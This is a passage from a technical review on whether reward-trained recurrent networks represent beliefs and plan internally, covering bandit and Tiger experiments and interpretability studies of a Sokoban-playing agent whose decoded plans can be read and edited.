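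Similar reward is weaker evidence than similar forecasts. Mikulik and colleagues could not compare action probabilities, because a task can have several optimal policies. For example, either choice is optimal before the first pull of two identical arms. But some suboptimal policies earn almost as much reward as the best one. In the two-pull example, a player who never explores earns over 99 percent of the optimum. The reference policy may also be slightly suboptimal, since Gittins's theorem assumes that play never ends.

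#### Comparing internal states

Mikulik and colleagues then applied their simulation test to the bandit agents. They recorded the trained network's pulls and rewards and fed them to the exact agent, so that both had the same experience.

The match was close from network states to exact states and looser in the other direction, as it was for the coin predictors. The close match supports weaker conclusions here than it did for prediction, for three reasons.

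One is the reservoir effect described earlier. The state here has 512 numbers, compared with 64 for the predictors, so an untrained network has even more room to keep different histories apart.

The measure of output error is also lenient, because for bandits it compares rewards. A translation that badly distorts the belief adds no error if the agent still pulls an equally good arm.

The recorded histories also cover only part of the problem. A good agent soon settles on one arm, so histories with many pulls of a clearly worse arm are rare, and the test provides little evidence about whether the network would keep correct counts in them. A coin predictor does not restrict its histories in this way, because its forecasts do not affect the tosses.

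### Whether reward produces good beliefs

Log loss penalizes every error in a forecast, but an error affects reward only if it changes an action. After a win on the unknown arm, the exact estimate of its payout is 0.667. An agent that estimated 0.60 instead would make the same choice and earn the same reward. Training on reward therefore puts less pressure on an agent to represent its belief accurately.

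Most reward-trained agents also learn to predict. The training methods of Mikulik and colleagues and of Kuo and colleagues both include an estimate of future reward, called the value, which serves as a baseline for judging actions. An accurate value depends on the belief. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to estimate value in tasks with hidden states, modeled on animal experiments. The activations of large enough networks encoded information about the exact belief, although the networks weren't trained to represent it. Smaller networks could estimate value without encoding this information. The networks chose no actions, so the result doesn't show whether training to maximize reward has the same effect.

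#### Adding a predictive objective

Kuo and colleagues compared two agents on the ordinary bandit, RL² and a predictive version whose memory learns only from prediction. They also tested both on tasks where gathering information is harder.

In the Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door and +10 for opening the other. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives a report of the tiger's location that is correct 80 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the version. Opening a door has a positive reward on average only if the agent is at least 91 percent sure where the tiger is. With 80 percent accuracy, two matching reports are enough to pass this threshold, raising the agent's belief to 94 percent. In the hardest version, reports are 70 percent accurate and the tiger changes doors with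 probability 0.1 at each step, so even an endless run of matching reports raises the belief to only about 92 percent.

The oracle bandit has eleven arms and six pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, pays a tenth of the good arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the good one. The best plan is to pull the oracle once and the good arm five times, for an average total of 25.55 before discounting. A Thompson sampler never pulls the oracle, because it guesses which arm is good and acts as if the guess were correct. Trying the first ten arms one by one, and staying with the good arm once it is found, yields an average of only 14.4.

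Kuo and colleagues also used bandits whose arms switch between good and bad states, and a cart that must find a hidden goal from noisy rewards. The table shows the average squared error in translating states after training, measured at the bottleneck layer that feeds the policy. The Tiger rows are for 80 percent accuracy.

| Task | Network to exact belief, RL² | Network to exact belief, predictive version | Exact belief to network, RL² | Exact belief to network, predictive version |
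|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with changing arms | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Tiger, fixed location | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | 0.080 | 0.029 |
| Tiger, changing location | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.065 | 0.0008 | 0.51 | 0.023 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

In the first three tasks, the exact belief was as easy to recover from RL² as from the predictive version, or easier. RL² did worse only when its bottleneck state had to be recovered from the exact belief, which suggests that the bottleneck held the belief along with details of the history that the belief leaves out. Both versions earned close to the optimal reward on these tasks. Training on reward and a value estimate was therefore enough to produce a usable representation of the belief, though not a compact one.

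On the oracle bandit, by contrast, RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently, so its reward stayed below the optimum. The predictive version found the best plan. The belief was fairly easy to recover from RL²'s recurrent layer, with an average error of 0.005, though results varied between training runs. At the bottleneck, the error was 0.065. The agent apparently kept the oracle's answer in memory but failed to pass it on to the layers that choose the action. An intervention is still needed to confirm this explanation, because a flexible translation can extract a lot from any recurrent layer.

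The predictive version was also the only one to approach the optimum on the hardest Tiger task. When Kuo and colleagues trained both versions on the moving tiger with 70 percent accuracy and tested them with 80 percent, the predictive version averaged a return of −15.9, compared with −25.6 for RL². The predictive version also adapted faster than RL² when the good arm in the oracle bandit moved from among arms 1–5 to among arms 6–10.

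Kuo and colleagues argue that better beliefs caused the better policies. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because predicting every observation also gives the memory far more feedback than occasional rewards do, which could help learning in other ways. In the cart task, RL²'s belief was clearly worse, but its reward was still close to optimal. Accurate beliefs seem to matter most when the agent has to give up reward now for information it will use later.

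#### A test for overconfidence

De Vries and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about reward-trained recurrent agents. They treated the agent's recurrent state as its best guess about the task and used the Laplace approximation to fit a bell curve around it. The curve's width depends on how strongly the state responds to changes in its previous value. As evidence arrives, a good belief should become narrower and change less from one step to the next.

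De Vries and colleagues trained 30 networks on each task, including a five-armed bandit and a small grid with a hidden goal. In ordinary recurrent networks, the fitted curves kept narrowing, but the KL divergence between successive curves grew. They concluded that the networks become increasingly confident without settling on an answer. These networks still earned strong and stable rewards.

The test does not compare the networks with exact posteriors, and an agent with exact beliefs could fail it. Suppose a network's state is a count of wins and losses, which changes by one unit after every pull. In the variant of the method that produced this result, the formula adds to the curve's precision at each step, so the curve can only get narrower. For the counting network, the divergence between successive curves would be roughly 5 nats after 10 pulls and 25 after 50, even though its beliefs were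 exact. A recurrent state can keep changing because it records the evidence, even when the belief it encodes is stable.

De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilistic model does not fully match the networks they applied it to. Their result shows that it is risky to read a recurrent state directly as an estimate with its own uncertainty. A comparison with exact posteriors on the bandits of Mikulik and colleagues could show whether the agents are overconfident about the arms.

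### Optimal exploration without planning

An agent can appear to plan, giving up reward now to gain information for later, without representing its future actions. In the two-pull example, the whole Bayes-optimal policy consists of three rules: pull the unknown arm first, stay after a win, and switch after a loss. A network that stores these rules can make the first pull without representing the second.

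This also holds for the larger bandits. The 8,855 combinations of counts in a 20-pull episode with two win-or-lose arms would fit easily in the networks of Mikulik and colleagues, whose LSTM layer alone has over half a million weights. Because the optimal action varies fairly smoothly with the counts, the network could also learn a formula instead of storing every entry. The formula would add a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average payout and reduce the bonus as pulls accumulate. The planning would still have happened during training, which passes the value of later pulls back to earlier ones.

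A network that outputs a value for each action and picks the highest comes closer to the loose definition of internal search, because it scores candidates and uses the scores to choose its output. But if it computes the values directly from the counts, it doesn't examine future actions. To plan, it must work out possible sequences of actions while it runs and use the results to choose its action.

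A forecaster trained on log loss needs only the posterior predictive, while a Bayes-optimal agent trained on reward also needs the value of information. Both can compute their output from a running statistic in a single step, so changing the objective does not necessarily change how the network computes. The bandit and Tiger experiments provide evidence that agents track such a statistic, but none of them tested for representations of future actions.

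Evidence of planning would have to come from the network's internal computations, preferably in an environment that has too many situations to memorize and where a good action depends on a long sequence of later actions. Researchers have found internal plans in some reward-trained agents by studying such environments.

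## Planning inside reward-trained recurrent agents

The best-studied example of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target can also block the way for the other boxes, and the problem may not become apparent until many moves later.

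In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 randomly generated levels with four boxes each and tested it on new ones. The network, called DRC for "Deep Repeated ConvLSTM", learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from images of the board, without being given the rules of the game or a planning procedure. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every move.

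### Several internal steps for each move

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, forming 32 maps of the board called channels. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers in the 3 × 3 patch around it, using the same set of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. One update carries information only to neighboring squares, except through a shortcut that spreads summaries of the whole board.

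Most studies use a version with three layers. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, which gives it nine layers of computation per move. Each run is called a tick. The network's memory carries over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

After a billion training steps, this network solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 96 percent for a large feed-forward network and 74 percent for an LSTM without the grid layout. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes. When Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more medium-difficulty levels, although it received no new information. The extra steps did not help a simpler LSTM.

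Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by this kind of behavior, without specifying a mechanism. But a network that applies good rules of thumb could behave the same way if it needs several steps to compute them. Later studies therefore examined the networks' activations.

### A plan that researchers can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

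Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and guessed that it would store its plan square by square. For each square, they probed for the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up. The correct push labels are "right" on the box's current square, "right" on the next square and "up" on the one after that. If no other box will move, every other square is labeled "never". Researchers can fill in these labels only after the episode ends, because the labels depend on what the agent does next. If a probe can predict the labels before then, it is using information about the agent's future actions.

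Linear probes recovered both quantities far better from the network's memory than from the board. Probes that used only the numbers stored at a square did almost as well as probes of the whole surrounding patch, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square.

The decoded labels formed connected routes on the board from boxes to targets, sometimes with a piece missing. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over ticks and moves. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels, a short but infeasible route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it. In others, a box's route switched to a different target. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. But their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from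 selected examples, and a route can change without the network comparing alternatives.

#### Forcing a detour

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route. They also added a vector for one direction at a single square to start the agent or the box along the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

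| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore has a causal role. The directional vector covered only one square, so the network had to work out the rest of the long route itself. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan had changed to the long route after four moves, which suggests that the intervention altered the plan and not just the individual moves. Taking the long route would not be enough to show this, because a network that chose one move at a time and avoided squares marked "never" might also end up on it.

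#### Why thinking time helps

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan came steadily closer to the agent's later moves. This alone does not show that the plan improved, because a bad plan can also closely match bad moves.

During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans became readable. The two measures were strongly correlated across versions of the network that Bush and colleagues saved during the first 50 million steps. This fits the planning account, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the interventions are better evidence.

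### Extra computation and pacing

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies another DRC and gives a more formal criterion for a causal plan. A plan counts as causal if a simple model, such as a linear probe, can extract the future actions from the network's state, and if editing the state to change the extracted plan also changes the network's actions.

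Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90 percent of moves 50 steps before they happened. They then tested the probe's causal role on 24,000 data points from standard hard levels, whereas Bush and colleagues had used simple handmade levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended 49 percent of the time. This rose to 82 percent when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. When they stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one, so it evidently keeps recomputing its plan as it plays.

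Forcing the agent to think for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time therefore seems to help by delaying an irreversible move until the plan is more complete.

The agent also gives itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began within the first five moves of a level. They measured the quality of the decoded plan with an F1 score, which accounts for both the probe's missed moves and its false alarms. The F1 score was lower at the start of a cycle than at matched times in other episodes. It rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

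Two interventions support the idea that pacing gives the agent more time to compute. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents replaced much of their walking with waiting, but the total time they spent on cycles and waiting stayed roughly constant.

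Training on reward evidently taught the agent to use moves for computation, but the network need not represent the value of thinking to do this. It could have learned a simple rule, such as avoiding a push while the activations for a route are weak.

A network can also make up for having fewer layers by computing over more moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared two related Sokoban models, one with four layers and one with two. At the start of a level, the plan decoded from the four-layer model was more complete. The two-layer model caught up over the next few moves, and the models solved almost the same share of levels.

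### How routes grow and compete

A probe shows the plan but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the planning procedure directly from the network's weights.

They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found 59 that hold routes. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store two plans for the same square, such as first pushing one box right and later pushing another down.

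To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference was not due to the number of channels.

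Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action as intended in 86 percent of cases, slightly more than the 82 percent with the earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53 percent with direct changes and 21 percent with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, a problem similar to the one Emneby and colleagues found in belief probes.

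#### Extending a route from both ends

The network's first layers mark short pieces of route near boxes and targets. Kernels then extend each piece by one square per update, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

Suppose a box has to move six squares to the right along a corridor. The complete plan is the label "right" on six squares in a row. If the network first labels the box's square and the square just before the target, one update extends the plan to two squares at each end, and a second update joins the two segments. Extending the plan only from the box's square would take five updates.

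Other kernels let a route turn. They are weaker than the ones that extend it straight ahead, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the extension. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a learned model of the game, because they encode where a box would be after each push.

The same kernels can also undo a route. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along it and weakens the last few squares, which lets an alternative emerge. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues took cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan was about to collapse and made the negative values positive. This prevented the collapse 85 percent of the time in the long-term channels and 49 percent in the short-term ones. In one large level, the network then planned a route through the wall.

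#### How one route wins

When two routes lead from the same box, their channels inhibit each other, which turns a small initial advantage into a clear choice. Suppose each update multiplies a channel's value by 1.2 and subtracts 0.4 times the other channel's value. If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, the values become 0.52 and 0.36 after one update, 0.48 and 0.22 after two, and 0.49 and 0.08 after three.

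Taufeeque and colleagues studied a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two moves. After they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The pattern of mutual inhibition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other networks, trained from different starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square can change the plan.

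### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

The DRC has all the parts required by the looser definition of search from the opening section. Its candidates are partial routes, scored by the strength of their activations. Mutual inhibition selects one route, which then determines the agent's moves. The regression transformers, by contrast, have layers that refine a single estimate. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to appear in a system like the DRC, a recurrent agent whose environment offers many branching choices.

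The score is the weakest part of the comparison. In the DRC, the same activation represents both a route and its strength, so an experimenter cannot change the score without changing the candidate. The score also doesn't measure expected reward. Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 moves long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

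The network never starts a normal level with routes already in memory, so this experiment does not show that it usually picks bad routes. Routes grow one square at a time, and shorter ones usually connect first, so the agent can favor short routes without representing their length, even though its training reward penalized every move.

Researchers have disagreed about what to call this. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this, because they found no separate value for each plan and no sign of several plans held at once. The benefit of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. In 2025, they did find competing routes, and on that evidence they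 called the DRC a mesa-optimizer and its activations a kind of learned value function.

The competing routes, the backtracking and the effects of removing connections are strong evidence that the network searches in the loose sense. The stricter definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, is harder to apply. The network's "objective" of joining boxes to targets without crossing walls is spread across many kernels, and no known activation represents the total reward of a plan.

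### Agents that also have to infer their task

The Sokoban agents don't have to infer a task from a prior, because they see the whole board, the rules never change, and each move has a deterministic outcome. The experiments therefore show that training on reward can produce planning, but not whether training a Bayesian predictor would.

The architecture may also matter, since a grid-shaped memory suits a puzzle in which each square affects only its neighbors. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network playing Sokoban and in a DRC playing a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

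#### When model-based choices do not require planning

Meta-reinforcement learning studies agents that infer their task, like the bandit players described earlier. Guez and colleagues cite *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) as support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behavior. A model-based agent takes the structure of the environment into account when it makes choices, instead of simply repeating whatever earned a reward.

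*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a common test, the two-step task. Suppose that going left leads to room X 80 percent of the time and to room Y otherwise, and going right does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. An agent with no information about which room is better goes left, ends up in Y and gets a reward. If it repeats rewarded choices, it will go left again. A model-based agent now assigns probability 0.9 to Y being the better room, so it switches to going right, which it predicts will give a reward with probability of about 0.69, compared with 0.31 for going left.

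*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* shows that researchers measure these patterns by estimating how the outcomes of the last few trials affect the next choice. But a network can make model-based choices without simulating either room, by updating its belief about which room is better and applying the rule "go right if Y is more likely to be the better room". If training always used the same transition probabilities, the weights could store that rule, just as they could store the Bayes-optimal policy for a small bandit. In some versions of the task, agents are told when the choices start leading to different rooms, but the rule only has to include this as one more input. Model-based behavior in a small task is therefore good evidence that an agent uses the task's structure but weak evidence that it plans.

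#### An agent that chooses when to simulate

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) studies a meta-trained agent that can explicitly simulate its future. Each episode takes place in a new 4 × 4 maze, where the agent can see the walls but has to find a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it restarts from a random square and has to find its way back, repeating this as many times as it can in 20 seconds.

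The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. At each step, it can move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a "rollout", which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the network simulates up to eight moves, drawn from its current policy, and predicts where they would lead. It then receives the simulated moves as input, along with a prediction of whether they would reach the goal. A rollout takes as long as 0.3 moves, so it saves time if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average.

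Jensen and colleagues built the ability to run rollouts into their network and trained it to predict its next position and the goal's location. The network had to learn when to run a rollout and how to use the result. After training, it ran rollouts on about 30 percent of its steps, more often when it was far from the goal or had just restarted.

The rollouts improved the agent's choices. Jensen and colleagues made the agent run a fixed number of rollouts just after it first found the goal, then prevented any more. Its average return journey got shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. The benefit was much smaller when they blocked the results from reaching the network, so most of the improvement came from the content of the simulations and not from the extra computing steps. Forbidding rollouts or shuffling their timing also lowered the agent's total reward.

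Jensen and colleagues then compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts that began from the same history. The agent became more likely to take the first move of an imagined path if that path had reached the goal, and less likely if it had not. The imagined paths are thus the candidates, the predicted arrival at the goal is the score, and the change in policy is the selection.

This is clear evidence of planning by an agent that has to infer part of its task. It does not show that training can produce the whole procedure, because the designers supplied the simulator. The link between inference and planning is also simple, since each rollout assumes that the goal is at the location to which the network assigns the highest probability. If eight unexplored squares are equally likely to hold the goal, a rollout examines a path to only one of them, whereas a Bayes-optimal explorer would favor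 a path that passes through several. The trained agents still explored almost optimally, so their ordinary policy presumably takes much of the value of information into account.

*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to simple choice tasks, combining meta-learning with a theory of how to weigh a computation's benefit against the resources it uses. The recurrent network learns which computations to carry out, and it approximates the algorithms and representations of optimal symbolic models. This suggests that a network can learn to control its own deliberation, although simple choices do not test whether it can plan a long sequence of actions. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) explores implicit planning by model-free agents in more open-ended environments.

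A variant of Sokoban could test for planning and inference together without giving the agent a simulator. Each level would have two possible targets for the last box, only one of them rewarded, and the agent would have to infer which from what happened to the earlier boxes. An experimenter could look for a belief about the targets in the network's memory and change it before the last box moves. If the network plans from its belief, routes should grow backward from the other target, and the agent should follow them. If the agent changed its next move but no new route appeared, it would more likely be using a stored rule that links beliefs directly to actions.
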